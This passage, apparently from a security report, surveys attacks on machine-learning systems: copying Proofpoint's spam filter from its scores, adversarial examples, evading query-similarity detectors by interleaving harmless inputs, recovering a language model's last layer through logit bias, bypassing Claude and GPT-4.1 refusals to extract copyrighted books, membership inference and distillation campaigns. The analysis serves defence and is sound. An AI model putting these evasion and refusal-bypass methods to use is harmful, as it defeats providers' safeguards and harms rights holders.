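- Where the attacker stood: a public contributor, who owned a web domain, edited Wikipedia or posted comments.
- Which permission the attack used: the right of any domain owner to decide what its addresses return, or the public's right to edit and comment. The developer's own download program then brought the material in.
- Whether any access rule was broken: none for the expired domains, which anyone may buy. Wikipedia lets anyone edit but forbids vandalism, so a malicious edit breaks a rule about content and not one about access.
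- What would have removed that access: hashes that the download program checks, for datasets made of web addresses, and delayed or randomly ordered snapshots for Wikipedia. For the rest of the web, only collecting text from sources the developer has reason to trust.

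## Getting past an email filter with only its scores

An attacker with no influence over a model's training can still choose inputs to the finished model, as spammers do. *Adversarial Feature Selection against Evasion Attacks* (2020) describes two of their standard tricks: misspelling suspicious words ("cheap" becomes "che4p") and adding words that usually appear in legitimate mail. *Data Driven Exploratory Attacks on Black Box Classifiers in Adversarial Domains* (2017) credits the second trick, the "good words" attack, to a 2005 paper by Lowd and Meek. Both are forms of evasion, and both work better if the spammer knows which words the filter counts. In 2019, two security consultants worked out which words a commercial filter counted by using the scores it attached to messages.

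### Copying Proofpoint's filter

Proofpoint sells email filtering to large organisations. Its Email Protection product wrote its scores into a header, a part of the message that mail programs normally hide. Stanford University IT's *Proofpoint Improves Spam Filtering*, a notice to the university's email users, explained how to find the header.

The consultants were Nick Landers and Will Pearce of Silent Break Security, a company that tests its clients' defences by attacking them. Landers and Pearce (2019), in *42*, a talk at the DerbyCon security conference, discussed how attackers can use machine learning. Pearce and Landers (2019), in *Proofpoint Functional Extraction*, released the code for copying the filter, along with the scored emails. MITRE lists the steps:

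1. They sent many emails through the filter and saved the scores from the headers.
2. They chose one of the scores to predict. It was called "mlxlogscore", it generally ran from 1 to 999, and a higher number meant a safer email.
3. They trained a neural network to predict that score from the words in an email, ignoring their order.
4. They searched this copy for the words that mattered most. "Calculation", "asset" and "tyson" were typical of emails with good scores, and "software", "99" and "unsub" of those with bad ones.
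5. They used what they had learned to write malicious emails, which then got better scores from the real filter.

MITRE's record doesn't include the number of emails or a success rate, so the case shows that the method can work but not how reliably.

### Proofpoint's response

The attack has an entry in the public catalogue of software flaws, NIST's *CVE-2019-20634 Detail* (2020). The product revealed enough about how it scored emails for someone to imitate the scoring, whereas such entries usually describe a programming error that a company can fix.

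Proofpoint's *Response to CVE-2019-20634* (2020) rated the flaw 3.7 out of 10, a low severity. The company said that the copied score was an intermediate result, not used directly to block spam, and that it updated its spam rules every five minutes. Most customers also used a newer engine that adjusted its scoring in real time for each recipient, so a copy trained on old scores would be little use against it.

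MITRE calls the attack a bypass of the real system, while Proofpoint's answer implies that a good score from this one engine was not enough to get an email delivered. Both agree that outsiders could raise the score, but neither shows how many malicious emails would have reached an inbox.

Proofpoint recommended that customers reject mail to non-existent addresses before it reached their own mail servers. Otherwise those servers would send back a bounce message containing the score header, so an attacker could collect scores without a mailbox at the target company. Customers could also remove the header, which Proofpoint said would not make the filter less effective. In its severity rating, Proofpoint listed the privileges an attacker needs as "none".

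### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, usually only a little, so that a model gets it wrong. The limit on the alteration is called the attacker's budget. For an email, it might be the number of words the attacker may add or change. Most research uses pictures, whose colour values can vary smoothly, and the budget, written ε, is the most that each value may change.

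The simplest way to calculate the changes from the weights, which Ian Goodfellow and colleagues published in 2014, takes a single step:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y))

Here x is the original picture, y is its correct label and L is the model's error. The gradient, ∇ₓL, gives, for each colour value, how fast the error rises as that value increases. The attacker uses only the sign of each number in the gradient, raising the colour value by ε if the sign is positive and lowering it by ε if it is negative.

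For small changes, the error rises by roughly the sum of each change multiplied by its gradient. If no change may exceed ε, that sum is largest when every value moves by ε in the direction that raises the error, and it then equals ε times the sum of the gradients' absolute values. A picture of 224 by 224 pixels has three colour values per pixel, or 150,528 in all, so changes that are each too small to see can together change the classifier's answer. In Goodfellow's best-known example, a classifier was 57.7% confident that a picture showed a panda. After one step, it was 99.3% confident that the picture showed a gibbon, although a person would see no difference.

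Stronger attacks take several smaller steps and recalculate the gradient after each one. If a step takes any value outside the budget, the attack moves that value back to the limit. This method is projected gradient descent (PGD), the usual white-box test of a defence.

### What the weights save

An attacker who has the weights can compute the whole gradient in one backward pass. Training uses this calculation to find how each weight affects the error, and the attacker carries it through to the input. It takes about as much computing as running the model a few times.

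Without the weights, the attacker can estimate the gradient by trial. To find the effect of colour value i, they raise it by a small amount h, lower it by the same amount, and compare the two errors:

gᵢ ≈ [L(x + h·eᵢ) − L(x − h·eᵢ)] / 2h

The term eᵢ means that only value i changes. The attacker can calculate L if the model returns its confidence in the correct label. Each value takes two queries, so the full gradient takes 2 × 150,528 = 301,056 queries. At ten queries a second, one step on one picture takes more than eight hours.

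Practical attacks work without estimating the full gradient. Square Attack, for example, changes the colours in randomly placed squares and keeps a change if it lowers the correct label's score. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) compared it with PGD on a classifier for 32-by-32-pixel pictures. The paper also tested a version of the classifier hardened by adversarial training, in which the developer includes adversarial examples in the training data. The accuracy figures come from standard runs of each attack. The query counts are averages from 100 further trials per attack, in which the attacker continued until the model made a mistake.

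| | Ordinary model | Hardened model |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with no attack | 93.07% | 82.60% |
| Accuracy under PGD (needs weights) | 2.25% | 51.59% |
| Accuracy under Square Attack (needs scores) | 42.67% | 81.32% |
| Queries until PGD succeeded | 6.7 | 20.8 |
| Queries until Square Attack succeeded | 63.4 | 71.6 |

Square Attack needed about a hundredth of the 6,144 queries it would take to estimate one full gradient for a picture this small. Access to the weights still made a large difference, especially against the hardened model. PGD, which uses them, cut that model's accuracy by 31 percentage points, while Square Attack cut it by little more than one.

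Some attacks need only the model's final decision. HopSkipJump starts with a picture that already gets the label the attacker wants, such as a real photograph of a gibbon. It changes the picture to look more like the panda photograph until the label is about to change, which puts it on the boundary between the two labels. It then tries small random changes around that point, uses the labels the model returns to estimate which way the boundary faces, and moves along the boundary to a picture closer to the panda. This commonly takes thousands of queries for an ordinary photograph.

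*Zen and the Art of Adversarial Machine Learning* (Pearce and Severi, 2021) ranks a model's outputs by their value to an attacker. A label alone is good, a label with a score is better, and scores for several labels are best. The paper also warns that saving an adversarial picture as a JPEG compresses it, which can erase the small changes that made it work.

### Attacking a copy instead

Landers and Pearce avoided most of these queries by building a copy of the model. The attacker collects the training examples once, and can then read the copy's weights and query it as often as they like. Nobody at the target company sees the failed attempts on the copy. Pearce and Severi call copying the most fundamental attack and advise using it "all the time".

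This works because adversarial examples often transfer, meaning that an input made to fool one model also fools another. Models trained for the same task on similar data tend to rely on similar features. For evasion, the copy only has to be wrong on some of the same inputs as the original.

MITRE's catalogue includes several attacks on commercial products. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley trained a translation model on the outputs of public translation services and used it to find inputs that made Google Translate and Systran change particular words, drop sentences or produce vulgar text. Researchers at the security company Kaspersky attacked their own company's malware detector without using its weights. They labelled a collection of files with the detector's verdicts, trained a copy on those labels, and changed malicious files until the copy accepted them. Most of the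 altered files also got past the real detector.

The product extracted each file's features on the user's computer before sending them to the company's servers, so the Kaspersky team could study that code to learn which features the detector used. Many attackers lack this advantage, and one who has to guess the features may end up with a worse copy.

### Open weights and closed models

Publishing a model's weights gives everyone white-box access to it, and the developer can't withdraw that access because people keep their copies. It also exposes products that other companies build on the same model. In a 2020 exercise recorded by MITRE, a Microsoft team tested one of the company's new products. The team found the public model on which the product was based and used it to alter a picture in ways that people could not notice. The altered picture fooled the product.

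A harder test is whether attacks developed on open models also work on closed models that a different company trained. *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) tested this with models that describe pictures. The attack altered one picture until several open image models processed it much like an unrelated target picture. The attack succeeded if a commercial model, given the altered picture, described the target instead. It succeeded more than 90% of the time on OpenAI's GPT-4.5, GPT-4o and o1.

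Members of the same group improved the method in *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026). They reported success rates of 100% on GPT-5, 97% on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and 30% on Anthropic's Claude 4.0, up from 98%, 83% and 8% with their earlier method. Newer models have since replaced all three, and the results are for images, not text. Still, keeping the weights private gave GPT-5 almost no protection against this attack. The much lower rate on Claude means an attacker can't assume that success on open models will carry over to every closed one.

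### Hiding scores and limiting queries

Removing Proofpoint's header would have made the filter harder to copy, and Proofpoint said that doing so did not reduce the filter's effectiveness. But a spammer with a mailbox at an organization that uses the filter can still see which messages arrive, and the Kaspersky attack needed only verdicts. Hiding scores therefore makes the attacker collect more examples or accept a less accurate copy.

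A provider can also limit queries or look for suspicious ones. Attacks such as PGD and Square Attack send many nearly identical inputs in quick succession, which ordinary customers rarely do. Eykholt and colleagues tested three detectors that compared each input with the previous 50. One, Blacklight, caught 87 of 100 Square Attack attempts on the hardened model before they succeeded, and 76 of 100 on the ordinary model.

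The attacker can hide the similar queries among harmless ones. When the researchers inserted more than 35 unrelated pictures between one round of the attack and the next, the attack succeeded almost every time. At that rate, a 15-round attack would need more than 500 extra pictures, which takes time and may cost money. The attacker also has to guess how far back the detector looks, and a wrong guess may raise an alarm. The attacker can also avoid detection by using many accounts, unless the provider compares queries across all its customers.

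Blacklight also detected 93 of 100 PGD attempts on the hardened model, but only because the experiment sent PGD's queries through the monitored system. Someone with the weights would run PGD on their own computer. Similarity detectors might have missed the Proofpoint attack too, because emails collected to train a copy don't need to resemble one another. A cap on the number of queries would have slowed that attack, but a cap is hard to enforce on a mail filter because it has to accept messages from strangers.

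Eykholt and colleagues argue that researchers have neglected such measures because they usually test a model in isolation and give the attacker unlimited access. They criticise *How to Cover up Anomalous Accesses to Electronic Health Records* (2023), in which a nurse or doctor evades a system that detects improper access to patients' files. The attack assumes that this person has the detection model's weights, which hospital staff outside the IT department normally wouldn't have. An IT insider who did have them could probably bypass the detector altogether.

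Real attackers often use simpler methods. Eykholt and colleagues cite a study that found a small number of pages that evaded a deployed phishing detector, none of them made with a published attack. The people who made the pages had blurred or cropped images and misspelled words, which doesn't require the detector's weights, its scores or a copy of its model.

The argument for defending the whole system is sound, but secrecy still isn't a sufficient defence. The clearest failures are defences that hide the gradient, for instance by adding randomness or steps that gradients can't pass through. In 2018 Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner examined nine recent defences that claimed to resist white-box attacks and found that seven relied on this effect. The researchers broke six of the seven completely and the other partly. These defences hadn't removed the adversarial examples, and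 attackers could find them in other ways, such as by replacing the step that blocked gradients with a smooth approximation.

In the tests above, adversarial training raised accuracy under PGD from 2.25% to 51.59% but lowered accuracy on unaltered pictures by about ten points. A similar loss in a mail filter could send more legitimate messages to the junk folder, so an operator has reason to accept a less robust model and put some of the effort into limiting queries, changing the filter often and combining several detectors.

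For the Proofpoint attack the four facts are:

- Where the attacker stood: an ordinary user, who could send emails through the filter and read the scores that came back.
- Which permission the attack used: the ability to send mail to a Proofpoint customer, and the right to read the headers of a message one has received.
- Whether any access rule was broken: none. The product supplied the scores, and Proofpoint's own rating lists no privileges as necessary.
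- What would have removed that access: deleting the score header, or at least rejecting mail to non-existent addresses so that strangers could not collect scores from bounce messages. Attackers could still have learned from which emails arrived.

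## Recovering parameters and training text through a public interface

Landers and Pearce used the scores from Proofpoint's filter to train an imitation of it. With some models, a customer can calculate actual parameters from the answers. Customers have also got chatbots to print long passages from books in their training data. Extracting parameters or text this way takes only an account and some money, but it recovers far less than the whole model.

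### Solving for a small model

The simplest case is logistic regression, a classifier that several companies offered through paid prediction services when Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, attacked it. The model multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results and a constant, and turns the total into a probability:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·x + b))

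Here x is a list of d inputs, w is the list of d weights and b is the constant. Rearranging gives

ln(p / (1 − p)) = w·x + b

The service returns p, so the customer can calculate the left side. Each answer is then one linear equation in the d weights and the constant. With d + 1 unknowns, d + 1 answers are enough, provided that no equation repeats what the others already imply. For a model with two inputs, the attacker could ask for these three predictions:

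| Input | Probability returned | ln(p / (1 − p)) |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.622 | 0.5 |
| (1, 0) | 0.924 | 2.5 |
| (0, 1) | 0.378 | −0.5 |

The first answer gives b = 0.5. The second answer is 2 higher than the first, so the first weight is 2. The third is 1 lower than the first, so the second weight is −1. The attacker now has the whole model and can compute predictions without paying for them.

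Tramèr and colleagues extracted models of this kind with 41 queries on average and 113 at most. At Google's minimum price at the time, $0.50 per 1,000 queries, an attack would have cost less than ten cents, however much data the owner had used for training. The researchers also attacked models they had trained in their own Amazon and BigML accounts. On Amazon, 650 queries over 70 seconds produced a copy that agreed with the original on every input they tested.

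Copying a small neural network takes more work because its equations can't be solved directly, so the attacker has to search for parameters that fit the model's answers. For one network with 2,225 unknown parameters, 11,125 queries were enough to build a copy that gave the same label as the original on more than 99.9% of inputs.

One defence is to return only a label. In the 2016 tests, this raised the number of queries needed by up to 100-fold, but the copies still matched the originals on more than 99% of possible inputs. Vassilev and colleagues cite later work showing that exact extraction is impossible in general, and that even finding a model that behaves identically can be computationally infeasible. These results concern the hardest cases and don't rule out extracting a model as simple as logistic regression.

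### The last layer of a language model

These methods are hard to use on large language models. The models take words as input, so an attacker can't change an input by a tiny amount and measure the effect. They also contain components that the methods can't handle, and are vastly bigger. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Carlini, Paleka and colleagues avoided these problems by starting at the output and recovering only the last layer.

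A language model produces a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and a standard formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Before that, the model has condensed the prompt into a much shorter list of numbers, the hidden vector. The last layer multiplies this vector by a matrix of weights:

z = W·g

Here g is the hidden vector of h numbers, and z is the list of scores. The matrix W has one row for each token but only h columns. In one version of Meta's LLaMA, W has 32,000 rows and 4,096 columns.

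Every list of scores is therefore a mixture of the same h columns. Suppose a toy model has four tokens and a hidden vector of two numbers, and the rows of W are (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1) and (2, −1). Three prompts might give:

| Prompt | Hidden vector, which the customer can't see | Scores for the four tokens |
|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 2) | 1, 2, 3, 0 |
| B | (3, 1) | 3, 1, 4, 5 |
| C | (5, 0) | 5, 0, 5, 10 |

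The scores for C are twice the scores for B minus the scores for A. The scores for any further prompt would also be a mixture of those for A and B, because four scores that come from two hidden numbers can vary in only two independent ways. The customer can find this pattern using only the last column and so learn that the hidden vector has two numbers.

Attacking a real model requires a more systematic method. The attacker sends more than h random prompts and puts the resulting lists of scores side by side in a matrix Q. Singular value decomposition (SVD) then breaks Q into independent directions and calculates how far the data extend along each. These lengths, called singular values, are about 14.2, 3.5 and 0 for the toy model. Two are above zero, so h = 2. In a real model, rounding errors make the surplus values tiny instead of zero, so the attacker finds h by counting the singular values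 before the sudden drop.

Carlini and colleagues first tested this method on six open models whose hidden dimensions they knew. For five of them, the estimate was within one of the correct number. For the smallest version of GPT-2, the method gave 757 instead of 768, and the researchers found that this model actually uses only 757 of its dimensions.

The same calculation also recovers the matrix W, but only up to a linear transformation. SVD writes Q as U·Σ·Vᵀ, where the diagonal matrix Σ contains the singular values. If the attacker keeps only the h largest values, U·Σ equals W·G for some h-by-h matrix G. The attacker can't work out G from the scores, because different versions of W can produce the same ones. For example, doubling the first column of W and halving the first number in every hidden vector would leave every score unchanged.

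### Reading all the scores, and what it cost

No company offered customers the full list of scores. OpenAI's API returned the log-probabilities of the five most likely tokens, and its logit bias option let customers raise or lower the scores of chosen tokens. Developers use this option, for example, to keep a model's output to a required format.

Together, the two features let a customer read every score. The attacker adds a large bias B to four tokens, which pushes them into the top five alongside the token R that was already the likeliest. If y is the log-probability that the API returns, then for each boosted token i

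zᵢ − z_R = yᵢ − y_R − B

The softmax formula subtracts the same amount from every token's score in a given answer, so that amount cancels out when the attacker subtracts one score from another. Each query gives four tokens' scores relative to the reference token R, so covering a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens takes 25,000 queries per prompt. To find only the hidden dimension h, the attacker needs the scores of just slightly more than h tokens, which takes far fewer queries than recovering the matrix.

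OpenAI gave the researchers permission in advance to attack five of its models and confirmed that all the sizes they found were correct. The researchers recovered the matrix itself only for ada and babbage, and deleted the data afterwards.

| OpenAI model | Hidden size | Cost of finding the size | Cost of recovering the matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
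| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld at OpenAI's request | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld at OpenAI's request | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

### One layer out of many

None of these methods has recovered the full weights of a frontier model. In the LLaMA example, the last layer has about 131 million weights (32,000 × 4,096), roughly 2% of a model with seven billion parameters. An attacker would know even these weights only up to the transformation G.

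Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to recover the layers before the last one. The last layer is a single matrix multiplication, which linear algebra can undo, but the earlier layers include non-linear steps. They also found no immediate practical use for the stolen layer, apart from hinting at the model's total size and possibly helping with other attacks. Someone who wants a working copy would do better to train another model on the outputs or steal the weight files.

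The experiment's main lesson for interface design is that an option added for developers' convenience can unintentionally reveal a model's parameters, as happened at both OpenAI and Google.

### Limiting the scores

Both companies changed their APIs after Carlini and colleagues warned them. The paper discusses several possible changes:

- Removing logit bias, or replacing it with a list of tokens that the model must not produce. Either would stop the attack.
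- Refusing requests that use logit bias and ask for log-probabilities. This makes the attack about ten times as expensive, but an attacker can still raise a token's bias step by step until the model chooses it, and so work out its score from the text alone.
- Adding random noise to the scores, which also makes them less useful to honest customers.
- Adding false dimensions to the last layer. The researchers made GPT-2's smallest version look as though its hidden vector had 1,024 numbers.

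Accounts differ on what providers now allow. *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* (Ellis, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that most commercial providers return only the log-probability of the token the model produced and no longer let customers bias the scores. But *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (2025) describes OpenAI's API as still offering logit bias, and *Beyond Indistinguishability* (2026) gives the usual limit as the probabilities of 20 tokens. The rules may well differ between providers and models, so the 2024 attack may still work against some of them.

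Ellis and colleagues tested how much an attacker can learn under the strictest of these rules. Their method, NightVision, works in two stages:

1. It sends prompts made of strange mixtures of characters, after which almost any token might come next. It repeats each prompt up to a million times and records the log-probability of whatever token appears. It then keeps the tokens that have appeared after nearly all the prompts, builds a matrix from their log-probabilities and estimates h much as Carlini and colleagues did.
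2. It times the model's answers to prompts of different lengths. For long prompts, the time is roughly β·L·ℓ²·h + α, where L is the number of layers and ℓ is the length of the prompt. The attacker finds the constants α and β by timing open models, solves for L, and estimates the total number of parameters from L and h.

Across 32 open models, the estimate of h was off by 23% on average and exactly right for four. For the larger models, the estimate of the total parameter count was off by about 65% on average. An attacker could tell a model with 10 billion parameters from one with 100 billion, but not from one with 15 billion.

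NightVision needed 12 to 190 times as many tokens as the 2024 attack would have, typically about 400 billion for one model, which would cost $400,000 at a dollar per million tokens. Ellis and colleagues didn't try it on a commercial API, where varying load and unfamiliar hardware would make the timings harder to interpret. Restricting the scores worked well, because attackers who could once get an exact answer for between $1 and $800 can now get only a rough one, at a price few people would pay.

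A cheaper way to guess a model's size, which doesn't require scores, is to ask it obscure factual questions, a 2026 method by Li that Ellis and colleagues describe. A model has to store such facts in its weights, so the number of questions it answers correctly gives an indication of how many weights it has.

### Getting a chatbot to print its training text

Limits on scores don't protect the training data from an attacker who only reads the model's text. A language model memorises some of the passages it trains on, and extraction means prompting it to reproduce them. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, recovered gigabytes of training text from open models such as Pythia. ChatGPT was harder because its developers had trained it to converse rather than continue a document. The researchers found that asking it to repeat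 one word forever made it stop responding like a chatbot and print training text 150 times as often as usual.

OpenAI hadn't published ChatGPT's training data, so the researchers compared the model's output with a large collection of text likely to have been in that data. They counted only exact matches of at least 50 tokens. The longest was slightly over 4,000 characters.

Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tried to extract whole books. In August and September 2025 they tested Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and xAI's Grok 3 through their ordinary APIs, which returned text but no scores. They chose 13 books, 11 of them in copyright. Most were already known to be heavily memorised by an open model, Llama 3.1 70B.

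The researchers gave each model the opening words of a book and asked it to continue the text exactly. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 complied. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 refused, so the researchers used a published technique that tries many variations of a request until one gets past the refusal. If the continuation was close enough to the original, they kept asking for more, often hundreds of times, without supplying any more of the book.

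They measured success by near-verbatim recall:

nv-recall = m / |B|

Here |B| is the number of words in the book and m is the number recovered in long matching passages. To find m, a program lines up identical runs of words in the book and the output, joins runs separated by at most a couple of words, and discards any passage under 20 words. It then joins the remaining passages across gaps of up to ten words and discards any under 100 words. A short match could be a coincidence or a common phrase, but a model is very unlikely to produce 100 nearly identical words in order unless it has memorised them. The measure misses passages that come out in the wrong order, so it tends to underestimate how much text was recovered.

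For *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* the results were:

| Model | Refusal to get past | nv-recall | Longest passage | Cost of the continuation requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Yes | 95.8% | 6,658 words | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | No | 76.8% | 9,070 words | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | No | 70.3% | 6,337 words | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | Yes | 4.0% | 821 words | $1.37 |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet also produced more than 94% of *1984*, *The Great Gatsby* and *Frankenstein*, but most of the experiments recovered 10% of a book or less. Extraction of *The Duchess War*, one of the 13 books, failed at the first step with every model. The same happened with a control novel published in July 2025, after all four models' training data ended.

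Ahmed and colleagues warn against ranking the models by these figures, because they adjusted the settings separately for each model and mostly report the best single run. GPT-4.1's low score reflects refusals as well as memorization. It stopped at the end of the first chapter, but the researchers recovered more text when they restarted from the opening of each chapter and retried after refusals. Low recall therefore doesn't show that a model failed to memorize the rest of a book.

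These results matter more in court than to readers, who have easier ways to get *Harry Potter* than paying $120 for an imperfect copy. In two US copyright cases, the judges noted that the plaintiffs had not shown that the models could reproduce substantial parts of their works. A German court has ruled that both a model's output and the text memorised inside it can infringe copyright, and OpenAI appealed the decision.

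The method used in the experiment also threatens private documents less than famous books, because the attacker has to know how the text begins and needs the full original to confirm that the output is real. The 2023 attack on ChatGPT did not require the opening words, but the attacker could not control which text came out.

Ahmed and colleagues notified the four companies on 9 September 2025 and waited 90 days before publishing. The method still worked on some of the systems at the end of that period. All four companies have since released newer models, which the study did not cover.

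### Membership inference

A model that prints a long passage from a book was almost certainly trained on it. In membership inference, an attacker tries to determine whether a record was in the training data when the model doesn't print it. The answer can itself be private. If a hospital trains a model on patients with a rare disease, learning that someone's record was included reveals their diagnosis.

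The simplest method uses the model's loss, which is lower on text the model predicts better. Training lowers the loss on the training texts, so the attacker flags any text whose loss falls below a fixed threshold as training text. This causes many false alarms, because any model predicts plainly written or familiar text well, even if it wasn't trained on that text.

The likelihood ratio attack (LiRA), which another group including Nicholas Carlini published in 2022, corrects for this. The attacker trains many reference models, some with the text x in their training data and some without. They measure the loss on x in each and fit a bell curve to each group. If the model under attack gives a loss of s, the attacker calculates

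Λ = p(s | x in the training data) / p(s | x not in the training data)

and decides that x was in the training data if Λ is above a threshold. *A Unified Perspective on Adversarial Membership Manipulation in Vision Models* (2026) gives the reason for using this ratio. By a standard theorem in statistics, the Neyman–Pearson lemma, no other test catches more members at the same rate of false alarms.

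Suppose the loss on a text averages 2.9 for models trained on it and 3.0 for models that weren't, with a standard deviation of 0.1 in both cases. A loss of 2.85 gives Λ = e^−0.125 / e^−1.125, or about 2.7. This loss is therefore 2.7 times as likely if the model was trained on the text, which is weak evidence that it was. To falsely flag only 1% of the texts outside the training set, the attacker has to set the threshold at a loss of about 2.77. At that threshold, the attack identifies only 9% of the texts in the training set.

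Researchers often report the AUC (or AUROC), which here is the chance that a random member scores higher than a random non-member. Guessing gives 0.5. The AUC in this example is 0.76, which sounds much better than catching 9%.

LiRA takes a lot of computation. *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) calls it the gold standard but points out that it can need hundreds of reference models. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) trained more than 4,000 models, with between 10 million and 1 billion parameters, to see whether computation was the only obstacle. When they trained the models in the usual way, on each text once, LiRA's AUC ranged from 0.547 to 0.699. Bigger models were not consistently easier to attack. Training on the texts twice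 raised the AUC for one small model from 0.620 to 0.744.

In *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) repeated a late stage of training for OLMo 2 1B, an open model whose developer has released the training data and its order. They added one document, chosen at random, from each of 7,814 pairs of similar documents. The attacker had a nearly perfect reference in the developer's own model, which had trained on the same data in the same order without the additions. Any systematic difference between the added documents and their partners therefore came from training on the added ones.

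| What the attacker can compare | Result for documents added once |
|---|---|
| The target model alone | AUC within 0.07 of guessing |
| The target and the nearly perfect reference | AUC of 0.767, with 3.8% of members caught at a 1% false-alarm rate |
| The same, with a refined score and a separate threshold for each type of source | 31.4% of members caught at a 1% false-alarm rate |

No real attacker would have that reference, although an attacker who retrained the model with the data in a different order would do almost as well. As with backdoor scanners, even a 1% false-alarm rate can be too high. If 100 of 10,000 suspected documents were in the training data, the version that detects 3.8% of training documents would correctly flag about four and wrongly flag 99. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) similarly found that when realistic proportions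 of members were assumed, LiRA's positive results became much less reliable for models that had not overfitted their training data.

Some earlier studies reported an AUC of around 0.8 on large language models without using any reference models. Many of them compared texts from before a model's training cutoff with texts from after it. These two groups differed in topic and style, and classifiers that never used the model could tell them apart even better.

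The attack works better on repeated documents and on collections. Banaei and colleagues could detect most scientific papers at a 1% false-alarm rate once the model had trained on them somewhere between four and eight times. When the model had trained on each document only once, 13 matched pairs gave an 80% chance of detecting that it had trained on the collection. A publisher with thousands of articles might therefore establish that a model had trained on them as a group, while a writer with only one article usually could not. The publisher would still need similar articles that the model had never trained on and a close reference model.

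These attacks require the model's log-probabilities for a text of the attacker's choosing, which most API customers can't get. The stronger attacks also require training reference models on similar data. OpenAI's API returned log-probabilities for the words of the prompt until 2023, when the company removed the combination of options that allowed it. Anyone can calculate these log-probabilities for a model with open weights.

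A developer can also train with differential privacy, which adds random noise so that no single record can affect the model much. Vassilev and colleagues note that this provably limits membership inference but does not protect the model's parameters. Strong privacy settings make the model less accurate, so developers often choose weak ones.

For the last-layer and book experiments the four facts are:

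- Where the attacker stood: an ordinary user with a paid API account.
- Which permission the attack used: any customer's right to send prompts and read the answers. Recovering the last layer also used logit bias and log-probabilities, which the API offered to every customer.
- Whether any access rule was broken: none. OpenAI approved the attack on its last layer in advance. With two of the four models in the book study, the researchers had to get past refusals, which limit what a model will write and not who may use it.
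- What would have removed that access: for the last layer, an API without logit bias. For the books, leaving them out of the training data, since limits on scores make no difference and the companies' filters and refusals stopped only some of the text.

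## Distillation campaigns and the meaning of unauthorised access

A competitor can acquire a language model's abilities without its parameters through distillation, which means sending the model a large number of questions and training another model on the answers. Landers and Pearce did much the same when they trained a copy of Proofpoint's filter on its scores. In 2026, US companies and government agencies accused several Chinese developers of distilling models through thousands of fake accounts. The accounts mostly gave the developers only the access any customer gets, so the dispute is about whether they were allowed to be customers and what they were allowed to do with the answers.

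### How answers pass on abilities

Developers call the model that supplies the answers the teacher and the model that learns from them the student. The student's developer sends the teacher a prompt x and saves the answer, a series of tokens y₁, y₂ and so on. The student then trains on the answer as if a person had written it. Its error is

L = −Σₜ ln p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

Here p is the probability the student assigns to the teacher's next token, given the prompt and the answer so far. A token adds 1.61 to the error if the student assigns it a probability of 0.2, and 0.22 if the probability is 0.8. Training adjusts the student's weights to reduce the total error over many prompts, and the student gradually learns to answer new, similar prompts the way the teacher would.

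The student can differ from the teacher in size, architecture and weights. What it learns depends on which prompts its developer chose. It also depends on how many answers the developer can get and how much computing power it has for training, according to *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. A student trained only on helpful answers has no examples of refusals to learn from, which is why US companies describe distillation as a safety problem as well as a commercial one.

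*Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a paper from the Washington think tank CNAS, describes other ways developers use a teacher's answers. They have the teacher write practice tasks, remove errors from training data or grade the student's work. When the teacher grades, it scores the student's attempts at a task, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. A score is much shorter than an answer but can be more useful. Judging whether a large program still works after being translated into another programming language, for example, takes a very capable model.

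The most valuable output is the reasoning that many models write before they answer. Companies usually hide it and show customers a summary. According to 许's *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, a Chinese financial news report, Anthropic trained student models on the outputs of its Claude Opus 4.8 model. Students trained on the full reasoning scored 80.4% on a programming test, compared with 71.8% for those trained on summaries. Hiding the reasoning therefore makes distillation less effective, but a student can still learn a lot from what every customer sees.

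### The campaigns against Claude

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with Claude.

| Company | Exchanges | What the prompts were for | How Anthropic identified the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading, and rewording answers on politically sensitive topics | Details of the requests, which led to particular researchers |
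| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Agents, coding, data analysis and computer vision | Details of the requests, which matched the public profiles of senior staff |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding agents and tool use | Details of the requests, the infrastructure, and timing that fitted its product plans |

Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad. By its account, the three companies bought access from proxy services, which resell it through large networks of accounts. One such network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the distillation traffic with other customers' requests. When Anthropic banned an account, another replaced it. Anthropic caught MiniMax's campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

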